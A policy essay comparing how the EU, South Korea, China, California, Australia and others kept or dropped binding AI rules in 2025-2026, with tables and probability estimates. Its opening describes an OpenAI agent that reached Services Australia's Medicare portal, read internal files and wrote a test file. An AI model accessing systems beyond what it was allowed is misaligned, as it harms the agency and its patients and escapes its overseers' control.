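| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
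| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Some accounts put the breach on 18 June, which was still the date in California.

The direct damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Services Australia rated the impact "low".

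OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It found the incident only when reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took another 29 days to send an email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that address once a day, so the message waited about 36 hours. The Australian side took the remaining nine days. In a briefing to its minister, the agency saw no regulatory implications in the breach, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

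A reporting deadline alone would not have solved this. If OpenAI had owed a report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York will require from January 2027, and had discovered the breach on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. An earlier warning would have required OpenAI to notice what its agents were doing while they ran. The law would also have to count such an event as reportable, which California's SB 53 mostly does not.

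The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and opened no criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

### The rapid review and the six duties

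The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September, led by the prime minister's department. On 12 October, before the review had produced a result, the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition for training in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

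On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese suggested that it had held back the full report for national security reasons. The recommendations include:

- considering compulsory reports, with deadlines, on AI that misbehaves or carries out cyberattacks;
- exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
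- considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and possibly a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

The new offence would deal with a gap that the Medicare case exposed. Hacking laws usually apply only when a person meant to gain access, and perhaps no one at OpenAI did. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors would only need to show that the company had not taken reasonable precautions.

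The same day, ministers announced mandatory safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law-firm note, companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
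3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new Australian regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said mandatory reporting would make sure companies report immediately when AI "goes rogue".

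Most of these duties exist elsewhere. The duty to publish frameworks resembles California's, and the duty to undergo independent evaluation resembles the EU's code of practice and the audits that Illinois will require. Albanese's claim that Australia is "a first mover in this space" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026) is therefore hard to accept for frontier safety. However, the Australian wording plainly covers models still in training or testing, which the AI Act may not.

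The Australian government has not yet published a bill for this plan. It expects to give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce one in 2027. It has not defined "frontier company" or "rapidly," said how large the penalties will be, or set a start date. As of December 2026, Australia fails the first test for divergence because no company has a legal duty under the plan.

The Joint Select Committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, gives some idea of how the rules might work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. Laboratories that train abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee would also stop regulators from basing penalties on information in compulsory reports, though regulators could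 still investigate independently and punish any breaches they found. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting early, but a regulator that first learned of a breach from a company's report would need other evidence to impose a penalty.

Finding qualified staff may be harder than obtaining legal powers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who would test models and investigate incidents would come from. The committee has asked for more money for the Safety Institute.

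The Medicare breach explains the content of the November plan better than it explains Australia's return to regulation. Albanese had promised legislation two months before anyone in his government heard of the breach, and the July announcement responded mainly to public unease about data centres, energy and copyright. He linked regulation to public opinion again in November, when he described the US midterm results as a sign that AI companies lose public support unless they have a "social licence". But the duties on frontier developers first appeared after the breach, and several of them match what went wrong in it.

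## What distinguished the jurisdictions that diverged

Vietnam and Australia faced similar choices in 2025. Neither had a binding AI safety law or a frontier developer of its own, and both had reasons to avoid friction with the United States. On 2 December, Australia published an AI plan without the mandatory guardrails it had proposed. Vietnam passed a general AI law eight days later.

A factor distinguishes the jurisdictions that diverged only if it was present in them and absent from those that held back. By December 2026 the EU, South Korea, China, California, Vietnam and Kazakhstan had diverged to some degree, while the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and India had held back. Brazil remains undecided. There are six plausible explanations for the difference.

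### The law already existed

A government that did nothing after January 2025 kept whatever laws it already had. By this argument, jurisdictions with AI laws should have kept them, and those without should not have added any.

The jurisdictions that kept binding rules had passed them before Trump took office. The EU's AI Act had been in force for five months, the Korean Assembly had voted 25 days earlier, and China had three sets of AI measures. None of the five countries that held back had a binding AI safety law then. Canada and South Korea are the closest comparison. Canada's bill died in Parliament eleven days after the Korean vote. New governments in both countries then put economic growth first, but the Korean government had inherited a law, while the Canadian one would have had to start again.

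Having rules in place before the turn does not fully explain which jurisdictions diverged. California, Vietnam and Kazakhstan added their laws later, and the Biden order was in force in January 2025 until President Trump revoked it with one signature. The EU and South Korea already had laws, but they also made choices about them. EU legislators reopened the AI Act but left its frontier-model duties unchanged, and the Korean ministry refused to suspend its law's duties but suspended the fines.

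An earlier law is the best single explanation for the rules that survived. It can't explain any of the added ones.

### Many bodies must agree to a repeal

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a law. In Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, the examples include the US president, House and Senate, and the parties in a European coalition government. The argument about AI rules runs:

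1. A law changes only if every veto player prefers the new version to the current one.
2. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they can all accept.
3. So jurisdictions with many veto players should keep the AI rules they have.

Suppose laws run from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict), and the current law is at 8. A body that prefers a 5 accepts anything between 2 and 8, because those laws are no further from 5 than the current law is. A body that prefers a 7 accepts only laws between 6 and 8. If both must agree, the law can't fall below 6. If a third body that prefers a 9 must also agree, no change is possible. A body that prefers a 3 and can change the law alone could pass a 3.

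In the EU, the Council and the Parliament must both agree to a new law, and usually the Commission must too. In the 2026 amendments, all three accepted a delay to the high-risk rules, but legislators rejected the Commission's open-ended start date and its plan to drop companies' AI literacy duty. Similarly, in American federal politics, a president could cancel an executive order alone, but the moratorium on state AI laws needed approval from both houses of Congress, and the Senate removed it.

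The veto-player explanation fits South Korea less well. From June 2025 one party held both the presidency and a majority in the Assembly, so it could have repealed the AI Basic Act without opposition votes, but it didn't. Veto players also protect only a statute's text, and the Korean ministry suspended the fines on its own authority.

The theory's main limit is that it predicts how stable policy will be but not its direction. In Tsebelis's example, having many veto players keeps budget deficits high in a country used to high ones, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. Similarly, requiring several bodies to agree protects the AI Act in Brussels and holds up an AI law in Brazil, where a bill has waited in the lower house since December 2024. Britain, which Tsebelis classes as having a single veto player, could have passed a frontier AI law more easily than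 most countries, but its government never introduced one.

Veto players therefore help explain why the EU cut so little and why Congress failed to override the states, but not which governments wanted rules.

### A market too large to leave

Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. As Bartram and Witney (2025), in *Will Trump 2.0 Kill off the Brussels Effect?*, explain, the EU's large market and its readiness to regulate often make it efficient for companies to apply European standards everywhere. The theory is about how rules spread, but a simpler argument about who dares to regulate follows from it:

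1. A foreign developer would rather comply with a rule than give up a large market.
2. A government with a large market can therefore bind foreign developers without losing their products.
3. So large markets should keep or add rules, and small ones should not risk it.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act when it was still a draft. They expect companies to offer EU-compliant products abroad when five conditions hold:

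- the market is large and multinational companies serve it;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- its regulators are competent;
- customers will not leave if the rules make a product slightly worse or more expensive;
- keeping two versions of the product is costly.

The last condition fits frontier models because a developer evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities largely once, for all countries. A company that has done this work for the EU has already done much of what California requires. This may be why OpenAI suggested in 2025 that California accept compliance with the EU's code of practice.

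Market size alone does not explain which jurisdictions adopted binding rules. China's market is large enough that Apple and Samsung put their phone AI services through its filing process. Japan, India and the United Kingdom held back from binding rules, though each has an economy roughly as large as California's. Vietnam and Kazakhstan legislated despite their small markets.

The theory also holds that other governments will copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this likely for parts of the AI Act, especially in places that trade heavily with the EU. Kazakhstan's banned uses and Vietnam's risk tiers resemble the Act, but that is weak evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) warns that rules can look alike because governments face the same problems or use the same vocabulary, and that proof of borrowing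 needs something like a copied template. There is such proof for South Korea, but it shows borrowing from the United States. The ministry justified its threshold of 10²⁶ operations by citing the American standard, which Trump had already revoked.

Other countries have also been slower to copy the EU's AI rules than Europeans hoped. Bradford (2025) wrote in August of that year that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on laws to reduce the risks of AI. Sixteen months later, none of the four has a binding AI safety statute. Even a government whose large market makes rules easier to impose may not want them.

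### Few domestic developers to pay the cost

Companies lobby hardest where they employ people and pay taxes, and governments there listen to them most. If a country has no frontier AI developers, the costs of regulating them fall on foreign companies, so its government should be more willing to do it.

The EU fits this argument, since most of the developers that its systemic-risk duties bind are American. Vietnam and Kazakhstan fit too. So do New York and Illinois, since the leading American laboratories are mostly in California. But California bound OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China regulates DeepSeek and Alibaba. Australia, Canada, Japan and India have few or no frontier developers and still held back. Across all these cases, the pattern is nearly the reverse of the expected one.

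One reason may be that governments hope for a national champion they do not yet have. That hope can discourage regulation as effectively as lobbying by an existing champion. In The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says adjusting the pace is "an entirely different matter" for a leading country than for one that is catching up. He fears that countries without frontier models will fall behind in technology, industry and national security.

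A government also has more power over developers based in its jurisdiction. California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI in its home state, while the Australian government waited 83 days for an email about the Medicare breach.

The argument would be stronger if it were based on how much a rule costs any company, domestic or foreign. California's SB 53 required little that the leading laboratories were not already doing, and no known model falls under South Korea's safety duty for frontier AI. Low cost probably made both laws easier to pass or keep. But it was not sufficient, because the British plan would also have bound only a few companies.

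### The rules serve another domestic aim

Governments often regulate AI for reasons unrelated to frontier safety, and Washington's policy change did not weaken those reasons. China's filing process helps the party-state control content, and the 2026 EU ban on AI-generated intimate images followed the Grok scandal.

South Korea had two such aims. Lee describes a series of scandals that began in 2021, when a company withdrew the chatbot iLuda within two weeks of its launch because of its abusive language. In 2024, Telegram users made sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls. However, the Assembly dealt with deepfakes in separate laws, which criminalised viewing sexual deepfakes and banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. The AI Basic Act adds little to these laws beyond a labelling duty.

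Industrial policy explains the Act's survival better. At least four-fifths of its provisions promote the industry, so repeal would have removed the legal basis for programmes the government wanted. The government renamed the Act's central body from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee", which Min reads as a shift from oversight to growth.

Governments that held back had similar aims, which makes the divergence hard to explain by aims alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a British plan to criminalise AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. India made labelling rules. Both governments met the public demand with narrow measures and wrote no general AI law. In Britain, a second aim, copyright, even slowed the general bill.

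Public opinion does not clearly separate the groups either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that average support for regulation was 0.29 points lower in the United States than in the baseline country and 0.30 points lower in China, after adjusting for age, education and other traits. Average support was almost the same in the two countries, though their national policies were opposite. They differed more in the odds of a score of at least five, which were about 38% lower than the baseline in the United States and about 36% higher in China, though the Chinese result is only weakly significant. Chinese answers on a political subject also need some caution.

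Media attention does not clearly explain the divergence either. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an analysis of news coverage and regulation from 2015 to 2025, found that the two accelerated together, but its statistical tests could not show that attention led to rules.

Almost any law serves several aims, so an observer can usually find one that fits an explanation after the fact. Domestic aims explain why Chinese rules are mostly about content and Korean rules mostly about industry, but such aims are too common to explain which jurisdictions regulated.

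### Low exposure to American pressure

1. The US government can impose tariffs, reduce security cooperation or, with its own states, withhold funds and sue.
2. A government that depends on the United States therefore risks more by regulating American developers.
3. So the jurisdictions that diverged should be the least dependent ones.

*Trump II and Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a paper for the French institute Ifri, describes a systematic American campaign for deregulation and a significant increase in pressure on Europe. Britain, Canada and Australia all rely on the United States for security, and there is some evidence that Washington's position affected each country's decision not to legislate. Kazakhstan, by contrast, depends on the United States much less and did legislate.

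South Korea, Vietnam and the EU all diverged despite depending on the United States. American troops help defend South Korea, the United States is Vietnam's largest export market, and the EU depends on it for both trade and defence. American states are more exposed to federal pressure than any foreign country, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), they enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 in the same period of 2025. That was a fall of about 10% in the first half-year after Trump's order against such laws.

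Exposure may have mattered less because the United States cared more about other rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, who in April 2026 blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI. *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that Britain, South Korea and Japan have narrowed their digital rules or stepped back from enforcing them. South Korea seems to have partly given way on matters Washington complained about most, and kept an AI law that Washington complained about less.

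The pressure also seems to have been more effective against planned laws than existing ones. Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the EU were all exposed to it, but only South Korea and the EU already had a law. A government can drop a bill quietly, but repealing a law takes a public vote and a reason. Vietnam and California still don't fit this pattern, because both legislated despite being exposed and having no comparable law.

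### The cases against the factors

The table compares the twelve jurisdictions on the six factors. For market size, "large market" means an annual output above $10 trillion, and "partly" means $3 trillion to $10 trillion. The other entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower. The table omits Italy because its law adds nothing for model developers beyond the AI Act, and Taiwan because it resembles Japan. New York and Illinois share most of California's political conditions.

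| Jurisdiction | Earlier law | Many vetoes | Large market | Few own developers | Other domestic aim | Low US exposure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Diverged: kept frontier duties, postponed product rules |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Diverged: kept its law, suspended most fines |
| China | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Diverged: kept content rules, added a narrow safety rule |
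| California | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Diverged: added frontier duties |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Diverged: added product rules |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Diverged: added product rules |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Held back: no bill |
| Canada | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Held back: did not revive its bill |
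| Australia | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Held back: promises a bill for 2027 |
| Japan | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Held back: law without penalties |
| India | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Held back: relies on existing law |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided |

No single factor distinguishes all six jurisdictions that diverged from all five countries that held back. The only factor at least partly present in all six is another domestic aim, which is also present in Britain, Australia and India. None of the five countries that held back had an earlier law or low exposure to American pressure, while every diverging jurisdiction except California and Vietnam had at least one of the two.

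Xiaotong Sun's University of Turku essay adds a society's values to the list, such as the American trust in private innovation. Values may explain the style of regulation, but they change too slowly to explain its timing. The United States revoked Biden's AI order less than 15 months after he issued it, and Australia planned binding rules, dropped them and planned them again in about two years.

### California, Britain and South Korea

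If only the six factors mattered, California would probably have held back. It had no frontier law, it was home to the companies that would pay to comply with one, and the federal government had several ways to punish it. Conditions in Britain were more favourable to binding rules. The governing party had promised them and held a large majority, and the country had a public institute that already tested frontier models.

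Control of the legislative agenda may explain the difference. Tsebelis notes that the government sets the agenda in parliamentary systems, while the legislature sets it in presidential ones. The British ministers who negotiate with Washington over tariffs and defence also decide which bills come to a vote. In California, Senator Scott Wiener could introduce SB 53 without the governor's approval, and state legislators have no trade deal to protect. California also has a "professional" legislature. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* defines this by staff, days in session and salaries, and connects it with greater attention to detail in lawmaking.

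All five countries that held back are parliamentary democracies, and none of the six diverging jurisdictions is an ordinary one. This pattern fits the table better than any of the six factors does. But it was drawn from these cases, so they can't also test it. The five also have close ties with the United States, and three of them (Canada, Australia and India) inherited their institutions from Britain, so the cause could be something else they share.

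South Korea is hard to classify for a different reason. If having a law is enough, South Korea diverged, and every jurisdiction with an earlier AI law kept it. If the law must also be enforced in the ordinary way, South Korea held back through 2026, and having an earlier law no longer distinguishes the jurisdictions that diverged from those that didn't. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) raises the same problem about the term "AI regulation", which people apply both to British guidance without legal force and to the AI Act with its fines.

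### What a dozen cases can establish

South Korea kept its AI law despite depending on the United States, and California regulated its own leading companies. These two cases are enough to show that neither circumstance always prevents AI regulation.

The cases can't show how much each factor matters. Six yes-or-no factors allow 64 combinations, and if every "partly" in the table is counted as a "no", the twelve jurisdictions fill only nine of them. Under this coding, California matches Britain on all six factors but had the opposite outcome, and Vietnam matches Australia and India but had the opposite outcome from both. Either the factors are too crude or something outside the table decided those cases.

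The cases are not independent either. Kazakhstan borrowed from the EU, and South Korea borrowed from the United States. American states often copy one another, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that Pham and colleagues traced shared language across 1,804 state bills.

### Comparative studies from 2025 and 2026

None of the recent comparative studies directly tests why some countries kept binding AI safety rules. The closest use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for small samples. Nicòtina and Bonifati explain in *Beyond the Surface* that researchers use QCA to identify which combinations of conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome, so it can handle cases where different combinations lead to the same result.

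Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to test whether income, research capacity and ethical risk explain how far a country spreads power over AI among local governments, companies and others. They scored the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia from 0 to 1 on each factor and on decentralisation. High income was associated with decentralised governance where research capacity was strong, and with centralised governance where it was weak.

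Their headline numbers are easy to reproduce. Adding up the smaller of each country's scores for research capacity and decentralisation gives 2.91. The research scores total 3.38 and the decentralisation scores total 3.76.

- Consistency = 2.91 ÷ 3.38 ≈ 0.86. This measures how reliably strong research capacity comes with decentralisation.
- Coverage = 2.91 ÷ 3.76 ≈ 0.77. This measures how much of the decentralisation the condition accounts for.

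Removing Singapore, one of the eight countries, raises consistency by almost a tenth, to 2.73 ÷ 2.86 ≈ 0.95. Singapore scores 0.52 on research and 0.18 on decentralisation. Sun and Chen also found that a slightly stricter threshold changed the combination that leads to decentralisation. Their outcome measure, decentralisation, is a poor stand-in for binding rules, because China scores as the most decentralised country although its national regulator decides which chatbots the public may use.

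*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 385 AI bills from all 50 American states. States tended to have many bills if they combined a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, or high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, have both combinations. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

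This is better evidence about California than the six factors provide, but it covers introduced bills, most of which fail. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* counts 1,116 AI-related state bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175, or 16%, became law. The partisan divide over AI may also be recent. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with case studies of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, notes that early state lawmaking on AI looked bipartisan.

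Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared the official AI policies of seven countries and the EU as of 15 August 2026 in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They assessed the policies as written but not their enforcement. They chose these eight jurisdictions for contrast and say the set cannot show how common any approach is.

Larger counts have the opposite weakness, because they cover many places but measure little about each. According to Burges Salmon's *AI policy*, a law firm's summary of Stanford's figures, the United States passed 25 AI-related national laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20, followed by South Korea with 17. The United States ranks first on this count despite having almost no binding federal safety rules. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) cautions that one broad law can matter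 more than many narrow ones.

The consumer website Comparitech scored 178 countries on their AI legislation. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Only 33 of 178 Countries Have Comprehensive AI Laws* reports that 27 of the 33 countries with comprehensive laws were EU members. Those 27 share one AI Act, so a statistical test that treated them as separate decisions would count the same choice 27 times. Counting the EU once leaves seven decisions.

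## Whether the record counts against tight correlation

The tight-correlation claim is easier to test than the explanations for divergence, because it only concerns how often other jurisdictions loosen their AI rules when the United States does, not why. The argument against it runs:

1. If the correlation were tight, most jurisdictions that had binding AI safety rules in January 2025, or serious plans for them, would have dropped or emptied them by December 2026.
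2. Several did not.
3. So the correlation is not tight.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises. If five of twenty jurisdictions kept their rules, several kept them but most dropped them. The second premise needs to state how many jurisdictions kept their rules, and the first needs to state how large a majority counts as "tight", since the word must mean more than a bare majority.

People who expected a general retreat in 2025 gave no number. RANE's February risk analysis, *The Future of AI Regulation Under the West's New Leadership* (2025), described the new US administration and European Commission as setting their AI policies "primarily by weakening AI regulations". In May the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the EU shifting from regulatory power towards innovation. CEPA's *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation* expected the American retreat to "pile pressure on Europe" but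 left open whether Europe would resist.

### A loose count and a strict one

Under a loose definition, a jurisdiction diverged if any binding AI law applies there as of early December 2026. Under a strict definition, it diverged only if, as of that date, companies owe safety duties for frontier models and an authority can punish a breach. The table applies both definitions to twelve jurisdictions outside the United States, counting Italy as part of the EU. The second column marks those that already had binding AI rules or a serious plan for them when Trump took office.

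| Jurisdiction | Rules or plan in January 2025 | Loose | Strict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commission can fine model providers |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Most fines on hold; no known model in scope |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | Binding measures, but no frontier duties |
| Vietnam | No | Yes | No | Duties on products only |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | No | Duties on products only |
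| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No | No bill |
| Canada | Yes | No | No | Bill lapsed, no successor |
| Australia | Yes | No | No | Bill promised for 2027 |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Bill waiting in the lower house |
| Japan | No | No | No | Law without penalties |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Law without penalties |
| India | No | No | No | Labelling and takedown rules only |

Five of the twelve jurisdictions diverged under the loose definition (42%) and one under the strict definition (8%). Adding the three American states with frontier laws changes these shares only slightly, to six of fifteen (40%) and two of fifteen (13%). California meets both definitions, but New York and Illinois meet neither because New York's safety duties start in January 2027 and Illinois's audits start in 2028.

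Two of the loose scores could be reversed. China has departmental measures but no general AI statute, so requiring a statute would lower the count to four. Accepting India's labelling rules as an AI law would raise it to six.

The EU counts as a strict "yes" only from 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The strict count outside the United States was therefore zero on 1 August, as it had been in January 2025. The strict share is low because such duties are new, and the number of places with them rose while Washington was withdrawing its own.

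The strength of the EU's "yes" depends on the AI Office's staffing and the law's reach. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that providers may not have to report similar incidents in future. Neither point changes the score, since the Commission can fine a provider for other breaches.

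### The probability sum

Suppose that "usually" means each jurisdiction follows the United States with probability 0.9. The figure is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* jurisdictions do not follow is the binomial sum

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* jurisdictions out of *n*.

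The fairest group to use is the seven with rules or plans in January 2025, because only they had something to loosen. Three of them (the EU, South Korea and China) have a binding AI law that applies. The chance of at least three is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − 0.478 − 0.372 − 0.124 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

| Group | Definition | Diverged | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
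| All twelve | Loose | 5 | 0.4% |
| All twelve | Strict | 1 | 72% |
| The seven with rules or plans | Loose | 3 | 2.6% |
| The seven with rules or plans | Strict | 1 | 52% |

If countries had a 90% tendency to follow the United States, the record would be very surprising under the loose definition but expected under the strict one. That is partly because the strict definition counts a country that never had frontier duties as a follower.

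The result also depends on the assumed 0.9 probability that each government follows Washington. If that probability were 0.7, at least three of the seven would diverge 35% of the time, and if it were 0.5, 77% of the time. The calculation therefore counts against the claim that nearly all governments follow Washington, but not against the claim that they do so more often than not.

It is also doubtful that the seven decisions were independent. The same companies lobbied in several capitals, governments borrowed from each other's laws, and Britain, Canada and Australia watch one another closely. When decisions move together, lopsided outcomes become more likely. In the extreme case where all seven act as one, the chance that at least three diverge is 10%, about four times the 2.6% above. A single probability of 0.9 is also unlikely to fit both China and Canada. The 2.6% is best read as a rough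 indication that 0.9 is too high.

### Laws from before 2025

Defenders of the claim can reply that the surviving laws show only that the retreat is delayed. The EU, South Korea and China had all passed binding rules before Trump took office, though some were not yet in force, and repeal is slow.

The calculation is much weaker evidence against tight correlation if only new rules count. Since January 2025, the EU has added its ban on AI-generated intimate images and China its rules on AI companions. That is two of the seven, and at 0.9 the chance of at least two is 15%. Vietnam and Kazakhstan also added rules, but neither bound the developers of frontier models. None of the twelve has passed a new law binding frontier developers since January 2025. The EU's model duties began to apply in August 2025, but they come from the 2024 Act.

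But if delay were the explanation, pressure for repeal should be growing, and there is little sign of that in the two democracies with such laws. The EU reopened its Act but left the frontier duties unchanged, and it is preparing for the high-risk duties it postponed. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk AI must complete from December 2027.

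In October 2026, South Korea's main big-business federation asked the ministry for 19 changes, according to 조 in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*. It wanted the law to treat AI that a company builds for its own staff differently from commercial services, and to hold a company responsible if it turns an ordinary tool into a high-impact one. It also wanted the government to settle the standards for high-impact AI quickly. Companies that expected the law to be repealed would have little reason to ask for changes that narrow and clarify it. Some lawmakers want to extend the law. 안 describes a July bill that would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI.

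### Delays as partial following

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* treats the American and European changes as a single retreat. It notes that the Commission proposed its delay the same week a draft of Trump's order against state laws leaked, and that more than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. South Korea's suspended fines are also consistent with a shared retreat.

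A yes-or-no count hides these steps, so a fairer method scores each of the seven from 0 (kept its rules) to 1 (followed the US fully). If Britain, Canada and Australia score 1, China scores 0, and the EU, South Korea and Brazil score 0.5 each, the total is 4.5 out of 7, or 64%. South Korea could also score 1, since a law without ordinary enforcement is close to no law, and that would raise the total to 71%. The scores are rough judgements, and a 1 for Canada is generous to the tight-correlation claim because its bill lapsed before Trump took office.

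The share of followers gets near 90% only if the EU, South Korea and Brazil all count as full followers, which gives six of seven, or 86%. That is hard to justify for the EU, because its delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over model providers, and the one-year grace period for those companies ended on schedule. Counting partial steps therefore makes a moderate correlation more plausible, but the correlation is still well short of tight.

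A partial step is also weak evidence of American influence when a government had its own reasons for it. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Draghi's 2024 report suggested pausing the AI Act months before Trump returned to office.

### How the cases were chosen

A search for jurisdictions that regulated will find some. This is a problem for the count of twelve, since Vietnam and Kazakhstan attract attention mainly because they passed laws. The seven are a better test because an observer in January 2025 could have listed them without knowing what they would do. If Vietnam or Kazakhstan already had a serious draft law by then, leaving that country out of the seven helps the tight-correlation claim.

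The list of seven could omit countries that had serious plans and dropped them with little notice. Adding five such countries, none of them divergers, would raise the chance of at least three divergers from 2.6% to 11%. There could be that many, since small countries' abandoned bills get little coverage.

### Leaving out China

Some readers care only about democracies, and China's one-party government had little reason to follow Washington anyway. Removing China leaves six jurisdictions, two of which diverged, and raises the chance of at least two diverging under the 0.9 assumption to 11%. Leaving out Vietnam and Kazakhstan as well reduces the longer list to nine democracies, of which two diverged (22%), and the chance is 23%. Neither figure is much reason to abandon 0.9.

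This weakens the argument from divergence the most, because it leaves only the EU and South Korea as democratic examples. If South Korea's unenforced law counts as following, only the EU remains, and one exception among six is close to what we would expect under a 90% rule.

Whether China belongs in the sample depends on the purpose. A British minister who wants to know what similar governments will do can reasonably leave it out, but it is the most important case for anyone worried that American and Chinese developers will race each other under ever fewer rules. Leaving China out also narrows the claim from jurisdictions in general to democracies, and its defenders should say so.

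Even among democracies, it matters which jurisdictions were exceptions as well as how many. The EU was the largest regulator outside the United States, and Washington pressed it directly. If a rule fails there, it fails for a market of about 450 million people, but the binomial sum gives the EU the same weight as Taiwan.

### Copying the US or reacting to the same event

In the second half of 2026 several governments moved towards stricter oversight at about the same time, which looks like correlation in the opposite direction from the deregulation of 2025. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena on 20 August. Both steps relied on existing law. California passed new AI bills in September, and Australia, which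 had set aside its own guardrails in 2025, announced mandatory duties for frontier companies in November.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* lists four ways policy spreads between governments: learning, competition, coercion and shared norms. A common shock can also lead governments to adopt similar policies without any of them influencing another, as when two towns on the same river both build flood walls after a storm.

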